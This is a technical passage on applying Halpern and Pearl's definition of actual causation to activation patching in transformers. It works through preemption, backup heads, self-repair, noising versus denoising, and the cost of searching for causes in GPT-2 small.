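"Answer" here means the text token with the highest logit. A forward pass has no loops, because each component takes input only from earlier ones.

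Choosing the range of values takes more care. Halpern assumes that each variable has finitely many possible values, and a variable passes the but-for test if at least one alternative value changes the outcome. A head's output is a long list of numbers, and some list would almost always push "John" above "Mary". If every possible list counted as an alternative, nearly every head would be a but-for cause of nearly every answer. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute actual causes for single predictions, using only variables with two values. They note that with continuous variables, someone must first specify which interventions are admissible.

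Patching supplies one such restriction, because the only alternative it tries is the head's value on the corrupted prompt. The resulting claim is that the head's clean output, rather than its corrupted output, caused the answer. In the 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss an ordinary causal claim with the same contrastive form: "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall."

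### The three conditions

X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ in (M, u) if the definition's three conditions, AC1 to AC3, all hold. X may be one variable or several, and x is its actual value.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: Changing X makes φ false under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

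AC1 rules out activations that the head did not have on this run and answers that the model did not give. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Most of the work is in AC2. To set up a contingency, we pick a set W of other endogenous variables and set them to some values w. Then we change X from x to an alternative x′ and see whether the outcome disappears:

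(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. If the test succeeds, W, its values and x′ together form the witness. The three versions of the definition differ in the values w they allow and the further check they impose.

| Version | Permitted values for W | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | With X at x and W at w, φ must hold, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values |
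| Updated (2005) | Any | The same must hold when we set only some of W to w, whichever ones we choose |
| Modified (2015) | Only the actual values | None |

In symbols, let Z be all the endogenous variables outside W, including X, and let z be their actual values. The original check is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

The updated check must also hold when W is replaced by any subset W′ of W. The modified version needs no check because it sets W only to its actual values. When X is also at its actual value, nothing has changed, so φ holds automatically.

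A counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 update. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the original version, A's loading is a cause of the death even though nobody fired that gun, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died if and only if A had loaded it. The updated check rules this out because if we change only C's action, B still doesn't shoot, and the prisoner lives even though A loaded. Under the modified version, we can't suppose that B shot, because he didn't.

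In 2005, Halpern and Pearl defended contingencies that depart from the facts, arguing that some genuine causes show up only under them. Halpern dropped them in 2015, reasoning that people argue about causes by pointing to what actually happened. The restriction also makes the problem computationally easier, but deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is still NP-complete under the modified version, and the number of sets we might have to freeze doubles with every added variable. Strobel and colleagues built a search that avoids checking most of these sets one by one. With three minutes per run, it finished every synthetic test with up to 28 variables and none with 34. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and including its MLP blocks or treating text positions separately would add more variables.

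Halpern proves that every but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition, with the empty set as W, so this common case requires no search. If patching one head flips the answer, that head's activation is an actual cause of the answer, given the chosen variables and alternatives. The choice of version matters when patching the head alone leaves the answer unchanged.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

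The standard example is a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Philosophers call this preemption, where one potential cause produces the outcome and prevents another from producing it. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone judges that it was the cause and Billy's was not.

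A model with only three variables can't separate them. If ST and BT stand for the two throws and BS for the bottle shattering, the equation is BS = ST ∨ BT ("ST or BT"), which treats the children alike. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, SH for Suzy's and BH for Billy's:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit)
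- BS = SH ∨ BH

The modified version now gives the expected verdict. Each row below works out the equations for one test.

| Test | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Billy's rock hits the bottle instead, and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle in the actual situation, so we may freeze BH at 0. The third row shows that with BH frozen, the bottle doesn't shatter if Suzy doesn't throw. Her throw is therefore an actual cause, and BH is the frozen variable in the witness. No set of frozen variables makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws, and freezing variables at their actual values doesn't change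 that.

The two older versions reach the same verdicts in a different way. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we suppose that Billy didn't throw. To test Billy's throw, we suppose instead that Suzy didn't throw, but then the further check fails because if we reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays intact even though Billy throws.

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, explains freezing as a way to isolate one causal path. Suzy's throw affects the bottle in two ways: her rock can break it, and her rock can keep Billy's from breaking it. These effects cancel out in the but-for test. Freezing BH blocks the second path, so only the first can affect the result. A backup head in a transformer corresponds to Billy, and freezing its activation likewise blocks the path through it.

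The frozen situation is odd, however, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock doesn't hit it. In some extensions of the definition, Halpern accepts only contingencies at least as normal as what happened. Rosenberg and Glymour, in a review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, object that this requirement would exclude the contingency that identifies Suzy as a cause. Halpern argues in the book that the contingency isn't so abnormal, but they find this unconvincing. The same worry applies to networks, because freezing one head while changing another can produce a combination of activations that no prompt would produce.

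### Votes and parts of causes

In the rock story, only one rock hit the bottle, but in overdetermination several potential causes all contribute, and fewer would have been enough. Halpern gives the example of two people who both vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass. Neither vote is a but-for cause, and freezing the other vote at its actual value doesn't help, because that value is a yes. No variable here plays the role of BH, because both votes counted.

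Under the modified version, the cause is the pair of votes, V₁ = 1 ∧ V₂ = 1. Changing both defeats the measure, but changing either alone does not, so the pair is minimal and each vote is only part of a cause. Under the original and updated versions, each vote is a cause by itself, because those versions let us suppose that the other person voted no.

If the measure had needed both votes, each would have been a but-for cause and so a cause under every version. The modified version therefore distinguishes cases where both votes were necessary from cases where either was enough, while under the older versions each vote is a cause in both. Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified version.

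He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both older versions. The converse fails. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under the older versions, each vote for B is a cause of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, making the count 9 to 2 to 8, one of B's voters switching to C would have made A and C tie. Under the modified version, a vote for B isn't part of a cause. Any eight votes for A form a cause, since A would have lost 9 to 10 if all eight had gone to B.

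Heads with small effects can jointly cause an answer, much as individual votes can jointly decide an election. If their effects add up, any five heads like head A in the invented example together form a cause of the answer, and each head is part of that cause. Patching only one head at a time would not identify any of them.

The modified version can exclude a component from the causes when another component triggers it. Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a gang leader who shoots a victim while his followers, who always obey, shoot at the same moment. Any one shot would have been fatal. Without the leader's action nobody would have fired, so the leader is a but-for cause. If we hold the leader's action fixed, the victim dies whatever a follower does. A follower can't be part of a larger cause either, because the leader alone already satisfies AC2. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict morally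 intolerable, although they accept it for machines, where it identifies the part that needs replacing. A transformer is more like a machine than a gang, but if an early head writes "Mary" and also triggers a later head that writes it too, someone explaining the answer would probably want to mention both. The older versions do count the later head, since they let us suppose that the early one had not written the name.

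### One model, one context

Each verdict concerns a pair (M, u), which for a network means one set of variables and one prompt. A different prompt is a different context, so it needs its own verdict. The verdict is either yes or no, with no magnitude to average the way researchers average drops in a logit difference. Halpern and Pearl call their notion retrospective because it applies once we know everything relevant about a scenario. They contrast it with the prospective question of whether changing one variable could change another.

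Someone who applied the definition to 500 prompts could still count the prompts on which a component was an actual cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention putting a probability on contexts, which gives a probability that one thing is a cause of another. That probability summarises results for single contexts, and an averaged effect can't replace it. In the invented example, head C had an averaged effect of zero, but patching it flipped five of the ten answers. By Halpern's result on but-for causes, C was an actual cause of the answer on those five runs. Head B, with an averaged effect of 0.5, was an actual cause on two runs. On the other eight, patching B alone did nothing, but B could still have been a cause under some contingency.

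### The choice of variables

Halpern and Pearl's definition gave the right answer for the rock story only after they added two variables to the model. This is VanderWeele's main objection in *Criteria for the characterization of token causation* (2009). In the three-variable model, the 2005 version of the definition counts Billy's throw as a cause, and the modified version still counts it as part of one. Yet nobody who knows the story thinks Billy broke the bottle, however they describe it.

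VanderWeele's second case has the opposite problem. A man is suffocating and will die at a certain time. A doctor can give him either of two injections or both, and each option would restore his breathing but kill him at that same time in another way. The doctor gives the first injection, and the man dies of heart failure. In a model with variables only for the injections and the death, nothing causes the death, because he dies in every case. If we add variables for suffocation, heart failure and failure of the nervous system, the first injection becomes a cause, because we can freeze suffocation and nervous system failure at their actual value, "no". VanderWeele suspects that modellers add variables until the verdict matches their intuition, in which case the definition contributes little. He also points out that people often withhold judgement. If we knew only that both children threw and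 that either throw would have been enough, we would say we couldn't tell whose rock broke the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength. It turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better, and lawyers already argue that way. Halpern and Hitchcock propose some rules for judging models. The choice of variables is partly subjective, but once we have chosen them, the world determines the equations. To claim that one thing preempted another, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause, such as the side on which a bullet entered. Different variables must also be able to vary independently. A single variable for "whose rock hit" would fail, because both rocks might hit, or neither.

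Halpern and Hitchcock would also trust a verdict more if it stays the same as we add variables. But Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 version of the definition a verdict can alternate between yes and no forever, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the old variables. The alternation requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about normality, a verdict can change from yes to no but never back.

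Under the modified definition, too, what counts as a cause depends on the model. Halpern shows this with a forest fire in which lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough to start the fire. Here are his three models of the fire.

| Variables in addition to lightning, match and fire | Status of the match (modified version) |
|---|---|
| None | Part of a cause |
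| "Lightning only", "match only" and "both" | A cause |
| "Match only" | Neither |

If we freeze "lightning only" and "match only" at their actual value of 0 in the second model, removing the match prevents the fire. Halpern defends all three verdicts, since including a variable for the mechanism shows that we care how the fire came about.

For a network, the modeller can choose heads, neurons or features (patterns of activation that researchers take to represent a concept) as the variables. The weights supply correct equations for any of these choices, so people who agree on the variables, the alternatives and the outcome must reach the same verdict, though people who choose different variables may not. If a researcher treats a block containing both a head and its backup as a single variable, they can't freeze one and change the other, and can conclude only that the block was a cause. *Neural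 Network Attributions* shows how to substitute each layer's equations into the next until only inputs and outputs remain. The resulting model predicts every answer correctly, but no head can be a cause in it, because only endogenous variables can be causes and the heads are no longer variables.

The causes found also depend on how the variables are related. Strobel and colleagues explained the decisions of a network that selects US food-assistance cases for review, using facts about households as variables and equations for how some of these facts determine others. When they dropped those equations and treated the facts as independent, the median number of causes per decision rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the causes found this way were spurious according to the full model. Even with the correct model, 68.7 percent of completed runs in their synthetic tests had several minimal causes,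 and 18.3 percent had none.

VanderWeele's point about withholding judgement applies less strongly to networks than to the bottle example, because someone unsure which head supplied a name can rerun the prompt and record more activations, while nobody can replay the throws. His complaint about the choice of variables still applies, because nothing in the weights makes heads a better choice of variables than features. Hitchcock suggests accommodating this by treating actual causation as a specialised concept that we lay over a more basic causal structure. Verdicts about actual causation may then be partly subjective even though that structure is objective. For a transformer, the objective part is what each intervention would do to the output.

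### Scores and cut-offs

The definition also requires an outcome φ that is either true or false, whereas patching usually measures a score. A useful φ has to be coarser than an exact value such as "the logit difference is 3.34". Any change in the score would make that statement false, so every component with even the slightest effect would count as a cause.

One option is to define the outcome by a cut-off. In an example by Strobel and colleagues, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and the outcome is a risk of at least 0.5. In their synthetic tests, the outcome is instead that the score stays within 0.3 of its actual value. They describe this as a modelling choice, and it can determine what counts as a cause. Halpern illustrates the problem with two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps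 60 in every case, but the amount needed to kill the fish varies. If it is 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it is 80, only A is. If it is 50, then under the modified version neither is a cause alone, but the two together are.

The other option is to make a contrastive claim, which Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper allows in the form "X caused φ rather than φ′". The test must then produce φ′, not merely the absence of φ. Their example is a forest that burns in June after heavy rain in April, but would have burned in May without the rain. The rain is a cause of the fire happening in June rather than May, but not of there being a fire. The same distinction applies to language models. If a patch pushed "Mary" below "the" but not below "John", the patched head would be a cause of the model answering "Mary", but this patch would not show that the head caused the model to answer "Mary" rather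 than "John".

Confidence has no natural cut-off, so a researcher asking about it has to choose one and state it. Questions about the answer itself don't require this choice, because the top-ranked text token either is "Mary" or isn't.

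## Testing one input by patching, step by step

The definition of actual causation is almost a list of experiments. In each one, a researcher changes a variable, holds some others at their original values, and checks whether the outcome stays the same. Patching lets the researcher run each experiment on a forward pass.

### The procedure

Suppose GPT-2 small completes the sentence about the apple with "Mary", and we want to know whether a particular head caused that output.

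1. Fix the outcome. State what needs explaining, for example that "Mary" is the top-ranked text token, and check that it holds on the clean run. If the question is why the model answered Mary rather than John, only a change to "John" counts.
2. Choose the replacement value. Usually this is the head's activation on a corrupted prompt.
3. Patch the head in the clean run, let everything downstream recompute, and see whether the answer flips.
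4. If it doesn't, patch the head again while freezing some other components, which means overwriting them with the values they had on the clean run. Try different choices of frozen components.
5. If that fails too, patch the head together with others, first in pairs and then in larger sets, with and without freezing. Keep the smallest set that flips the answer.

A flip at step 3 means the head is a but-for cause, and so an actual cause under every version of the definition. A flip at step 4 means it is an actual cause under the modified version, with the frozen components as the witness. The head is then also an actual cause under the two older versions, because Halpern proved that whatever is a cause under the modified version is a cause under those two.

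Step 5 is less conclusive. A pair of heads counts as a cause only if neither head passes the test alone under any choice of frozen components, and trying a few choices doesn't establish that. A flip at step 5 does guarantee that the set contains a cause, but some of its members may have played no part.

If nothing flips, we have learned little. Another replacement value might have worked, or another choice of frozen components, or another partner.

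Freezing a component upstream of the patched head does nothing, since the patch can't reach it, so it makes sense to begin step 4 by freezing all the downstream components. The head can then affect the output only through what it adds directly to the residual stream, which is the restriction Wang and colleagues used to identify the name mover heads. This test takes a single run. A head that works by passing information to later heads will fail it, because those heads are frozen. For such a head, the right choice is to freeze only some of the downstream components.

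### A head that no single patch reveals

Suppose a model has a main head and a backup head. It answers correctly when the contributions to the logit difference add up to more than 0. The main head contributes 3. The backup head contributes 0 while the main head is working, and 3 if someone silences the main head by patching in a 0. The rest of the model contributes −1.

| Test | Main head | Backup | Others | Total | Answer |
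|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| Patch the main head | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| Patch the main head, freeze the backup | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Wrong |

Patching the main head leaves the total at 2, so the answer doesn't flip. If the model treats every prompt this way, the head's per-example effect is always 0, and so are the mean, the median, the standard deviation and the share of flips. You can't distinguish this head from one that does nothing by looking at the individual effects or any summary of them. Patching the backup also has no effect, because its clean value is already 0.

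In the third row, the researcher holds the backup at the 0 it contributed on the clean run, and the answer flips. The main head is therefore an actual cause of the right answer. The backup is the witness but is not itself a cause.

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, reject this verdict. Their argument starts from a switch that sends current through one of two circuits. Either circuit makes a light flash, so most people wouldn't call the switch a cause of the flash. Under Halpern's modified definition, it is a cause, because we can freeze the idle circuit at "off" and then flip the switch. The two-head model has the same structure, with a backup that is on exactly when the main head is off. Any definition that excludes the switch as a cause must therefore also exclude the main head.

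In Lee and Bareinboim's definition, a variable can belong to the witness only if changing the candidate cause doesn't change that variable. The backup head changes when we patch the main head, so we can't freeze it. The main head would count as a cause under their definition if the outcome included which head supplied the name, but the outcome here is just the token "Mary", which is the same whichever head supplied it.

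The disagreement is more about which question to ask than about what the network did. The clean run shows that the main head supplied the name, since it wrote 3 and the backup wrote 0. The first patch shows that the answer did not depend on the main head. Halpern's verdict is about whether the answer depended on that head with the backup frozen at 0, and it is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what they froze.

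### Both heads active

Now let each head contribute 3 whatever the other one does.

| Test | First head | Second head | Others | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | Right |
| Patch the first head | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| Patch the first head, freeze the second | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Right |
| Patch both heads | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Wrong |

Freezing the second head at its clean value no longer helps, because that value, 3, is enough for the right answer. Only the last test flips the answer, and each version of the definition treats the heads like two votes for a measure that needs only one. Under the modified version, the pair is the cause and each head is part of it, while under the original version each head is a cause by itself, with the other head's 0 as the contingency. The original version's further check also holds, because restoring the first head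 to 3 while the second stays at 0 gives a total of 2.

Single patches are more informative here than in the first model. Patching either head lowers the total from 5 to 2 but doesn't flip the output, because the heads are redundant. An averaged effect of 3 would probably be enough to include both heads in a published circuit. In the first model, patching the main head alone changed neither the total nor the output.

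### Backup heads in real models

Wang and colleagues reported backup name mover heads in 2022, and *The Hydra Effect* described similar compensation in 2023. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the work that followed. Callum McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so anything that weakens the prediction also weakens the suppression. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found neurons in late layers that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when a researcher removes that head. They called this compensation self-repair and concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single explanation.

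GPT-2 small can be compared with the two-head model using results from *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name mover heads at once, and the average logit difference, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

They also ran the equivalent of step 4. After removing the name movers, they froze the heads their method had identified as backups at their values from the intact model, and the logit difference fell sharply. This is good evidence that compensation was hiding the name movers' role. However, the result is an average over prompts, so a conclusion about the sentence with the apple would require the same test on that sentence.

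A researcher must find the right heads before freezing them, and Gong and colleagues prove that finding them can be impossible from the intact model alone. For example, if the two-head model had a third head that always contributed 0, that head would look exactly like the backup on the clean run, and patching either one would do nothing. The two would differ only after the main head was removed, when removing the backup would lower the total from 2 to −1 and removing the third head would still change nothing.

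Gong and colleagues score each head by how much the size of its effect increases when the name movers are removed. They measured how well this score ranked the eight backups above the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Someone studying a single run can use the method to shortlist components to freeze.

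Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They measure an intervention as a dose λ, where 1 leaves a component at its clean value, −1 gives it the value from a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then track how much a later component *r* contributes to the answer:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If γ_r is negative, the later component moves against the earlier one, and they call it a counterweight. On this account, it was already pulling against the earlier component on the clean run, and an ablation only releases that pull. They tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, which would be unexpected if a component stayed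 idle until some threshold. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

That is strong evidence against a simple on-off backup, at least for these components. It is weaker evidence that a single mechanism explains all self-repair, since three of the ten heads didn't fit and the researchers chose the 81 components for their readable links to words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress predictions almost stopped suppressing them.

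When the researchers hid the retrieval heads' direct output from the later heads without removing it altogether, the suppressing heads contributed more, but the backups hardly reacted. Cutting the direct connection between a main head and its backup may therefore not reproduce what happens when the main head is gone, so step 4 should include freezing the backup's output, not just editing its input.

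The test works the same way for a counterweight as for a backup that switches on. Suppose the main head contributes 4, a counterweight −1 and everything else −1, for a total of 2. Silencing the main head raises the counterweight's contribution to 2, so the total is 1 and the answer stays correct. If we also freeze the counterweight at −1, the total is −2 and the answer flips.

### What single ablations miss

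Before most of this work, Mueller (2024) warned in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers had adopted the but-for test without addressing its known problems. The first is redundancy, which takes the form of overdetermination or preemption. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. In both cases, a search that ablates one component at a time will systematically miss causes. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, published circuits will underreport those kinds.

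The two-head model contradicts Mueller's claim that, in preemption, simple ablation would reveal the component that produces the effect, with only the backup staying hidden until we ablate the first component. Ablating the main head leaves the total at 2, so simple ablation reveals neither head. The same is true of the rock-throwing story he retells a few sentences earlier, where stopping the first rock doesn't save the bottle.

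Mueller's remark does hold when the backup compensates only partly and the researcher looks at scores. If the backup recovered only 70 percent of the loss, it would contribute 2.1, and silencing the main head would lower the total from 2 to 1.1. The researcher could detect the head from that drop, though the answer still wouldn't flip. So Mueller is roughly right about the averaged scores that most papers report, but the main head can be as hard to find as its backup when the researcher is asking what caused an answer on one run.

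Mueller does not claim that overdetermination is common. In 2024 he knew of no group of components in a large language model where a subset had the same effect as the whole. He notes that contributions usually add up, in which case each component has a measurable effect of its own. The model with both heads active is additive, and each head could be identified from its score. Mueller worries about cases where a later component saturates. If two neurons can each push it nearly to its maximum activation, removing either one barely changes that activation, so the scores no longer show that either neuron matters.

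His second warning is that an outcome can depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the outcome depending on the earlier one. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. In a network, an early head might write a wrong name and also trigger a later head that erases it. Patching the early head changes the later one, and patching the later one flips the answer. But the early head is not a cause of the right answer, since without it there would have been nothing to erase. Each candidate therefore has to pass the test against the final answer itself.

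As a remedy, Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, greedily if necessary, and intervening in both directions by silencing active components and activating silent ones.

### Interaction effects

In 2026 Mueller and others introduced a way to measure this problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising a component measures both the effect that runs through the component alone and an interaction, which is how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Denoising measures the first.

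noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Four runs are enough to compute the interaction. It equals the metric on the clean run, minus its value on the clean run with the component noised, minus its value on the corrupted run with the component denoised, plus its value on the unpatched corrupted run.

For the first two-head model, suppose the corrupted prompt contains no name for either head to copy, so both contribute 0 and the total is −1. Denoising the main head raises the total to 2, an effect of 3. Noising it leaves the total at 2, an effect of 0. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + (−1) = −3, which exactly cancels the denoising effect of 3.

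Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small comes close to this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged effects across 1,000 pairs of prompts, where each corrupted prompt contained three different names and repeated none of them. The head had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, and an interaction of −2.281. Its noising effect was 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher who noised one head at a time would conclude that head 9.9, the best-known name mover, matters relatively little.

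Denoising can also miss heads that matter. Some earlier heads in the circuit detect that a name occurs twice, and they matter only because later heads use their output. Restoring one of them in an otherwise corrupted run has almost no effect, so ranking by denoising drops most of them from the circuit. How closely noising and denoising agree also depends on the corrupted prompt. Their rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. The interaction between the patch and the change of prompt shrinks when both alter the activations only slightly, and it disappears if the later layers respond linearly.

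Two heads can be redundant for the answer even when their interaction in the scores is zero. In the model with both heads active, the totals give 5 − 2 − 2 + (−1) = 0. But if we write 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same four runs give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either head alone is enough for the right answer.

We also can't tell from the interaction which other components are involved. Wang and colleagues described four of their eight backups as behaving like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, as expected of stand-ins. Yet three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other heads did compensate. The noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Repair seems more modest here than in the results from Gong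 and colleagues, but they set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave them values from a corrupted prompt.

Groups of heads also interact, which complicates step 5. Patching the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger patch lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is disabled. Adding a head to the patched set can therefore undo a flip, so even if patching a large set causes no flip, patching a smaller set inside it might.

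### Which replacement value

A failed patch rules out only the values the researcher tried, but the definition covers every permitted value. Permitting all possible values wouldn't help, because nearly every head would then count as a cause.

The standard methods change a head's activation by different amounts, and these amounts also vary by prompt. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting an activation to zero, or to its dataset mean, changes it by an uncontrolled amount that depends on the data. Zero could lie well beyond the partner prompt's value on one sentence and close to the clean value on another. If zeroing a head flips an answer and swapping in the partner's value doesn't, the reason may simply be that zeroing changed the activation more.

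Permitting more values produces more but-for causes, but it can also remove a cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, neither woman could have saved Bob alone, so under the modified definition they are a cause together and Jane is part of it. If Julie could also have given nothing, she could have saved him by herself, so the pair is no longer minimal and Jane is no longer part of a cause, although she did the same thing in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

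The same thing happens with the two active heads. If the second head's permitted values include −3, perhaps because it copies the wrong name on some prompt, patching in that value gives 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so the second head is a but-for cause. If 0 is still the only alternative value for the first head, the first head is no longer part of any cause. Whether two heads jointly caused an answer therefore depends on the values permitted for both.

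A natural remedy is to allow only normal values. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that some such restriction is unavoidable. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Few people would call the antidote a cause of the survival. But the same equations describe a forest fire where lightning and a match would each have been enough, and people do call both of those causes. A definition based only on the equations therefore cannot separate the two cases. To separate them, Halpern requires a contingency to be at least as normal as what happened. A world where the coffee is poisoned does not meet this requirement, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

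An obvious standard for a single activation is whether its value occurs on ordinary prompts. A value copied from a real prompt meets this standard automatically. Ahmad and colleagues likewise claim their linear law only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural values, and the response levels off below −1.

Rosenberg and Glymour's objection about Suzy also applies to combinations. In the first two-head model, the decisive test sets both heads to 0 even though the sentence contains a name. A strict normality rule might forbid that, in which case the main head would no longer count as a cause. The researcher therefore has to choose between freezing and strict normality.

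### Denoising as a contingency

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend denoising for OR gates such as the model with both heads active. Restoring either head in the corrupted run raises the total from −1 to 2 and makes the answer correct.

This result carries some weight under the original definition, because we can treat the corrupted values of the other components as the contingency. The answer is wrong in the corrupted run, without the head, and right in the denoised run, with it. The modified definition doesn't allow this contingency, because the other components didn't have those values on the clean run. Under that definition, a successful denoising patch is only a reason to go back to the clean run and try steps 4 and 5.

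Even under the older versions, a single denoising patch is an incomplete test, because these versions also require the answer to stay right when we return any of the other components to their clean values. Suppose we add an early head to the first two-head model, and it only passes the name to the backup. On the corrupted prompt, all three heads output nothing and the total is −1. If we restore the early head, the backup has a name to copy and the main head still outputs nothing, so the backup contributes 3 and the answer is right. Denoising alone would therefore credit the early head. But the backup contributed nothing on the clean run, so the early head had no effect on the answer there, like Billy, whose rock never hit the bottle. When we return the backup to its clean value of 0, the answer is wrong again, so the early head doesn't meet the added requirement.

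### The cost of the search

Steps 1 to 3 take little compute. Patching every head in GPT-2 small once on one prompt takes 144 runs. Without freezing, step 5 takes 10,296 runs for all pairs of heads and 487,344 for all triples.

Freezing takes far more computation. A head in layer 9 has 24 heads and three MLP blocks downstream, which makes 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible choices of what to freeze. A head in layer 0 has 132 heads and 12 MLP blocks downstream, and no computer could test all 2¹⁴⁴ choices. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise conclude that the only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction are infeasible for the models people care about.

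Lee and Bareinboim have an algorithm that is much faster on some causal models. To test whether one variable causes another, it follows each path between them and considers only variables that can influence that path. Its running time grows as

n² · d^O(kL)

where *n* is the number of variables, *d* the number of values each can take, *k* the largest number of direct inputs to any variable, and *L* the length of the longest path. With *k* and *L* fixed, the time grows only with the square of *n*. On random models with 20 two-valued variables and at most three inputs each, the median time was under a second, while checkers for three earlier definitions, Halpern's modified one among them, passed a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables.

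Transformers are close to the worst case for this method. Every head reads from a residual stream that all earlier layers have written to, so a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has direct inputs from 132 other heads, whereas the fast tests allowed only three. The algorithm also uses Lee and Bareinboim's own definition of a cause, under which the main head in the two-head model doesn't qualify. The algorithm could still be useful on a small, already extracted circuit with a few values per head.

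Another option is to sample, as Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) do in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Their example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Changing only her gender wouldn't help, because the bank would then check her credit and refuse her anyway. Changing only her credit wouldn't help either, because the bank wouldn't check it. But the credit check, which corresponds to the silent backup, never ran, so Alice never failed it. If we freeze that fact, changing her gender gets her the loan.

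Halpern's definition requires that at least one choice of frozen variables reveal a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues randomly choose which variables to freeze, along with replacement values, and report how strongly the outcome depends on the candidate on average. Their score ranks Alice's credit above her gender without freezing, but ranks gender first with freezing. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is above zero if and only if the candidate is an actual cause.

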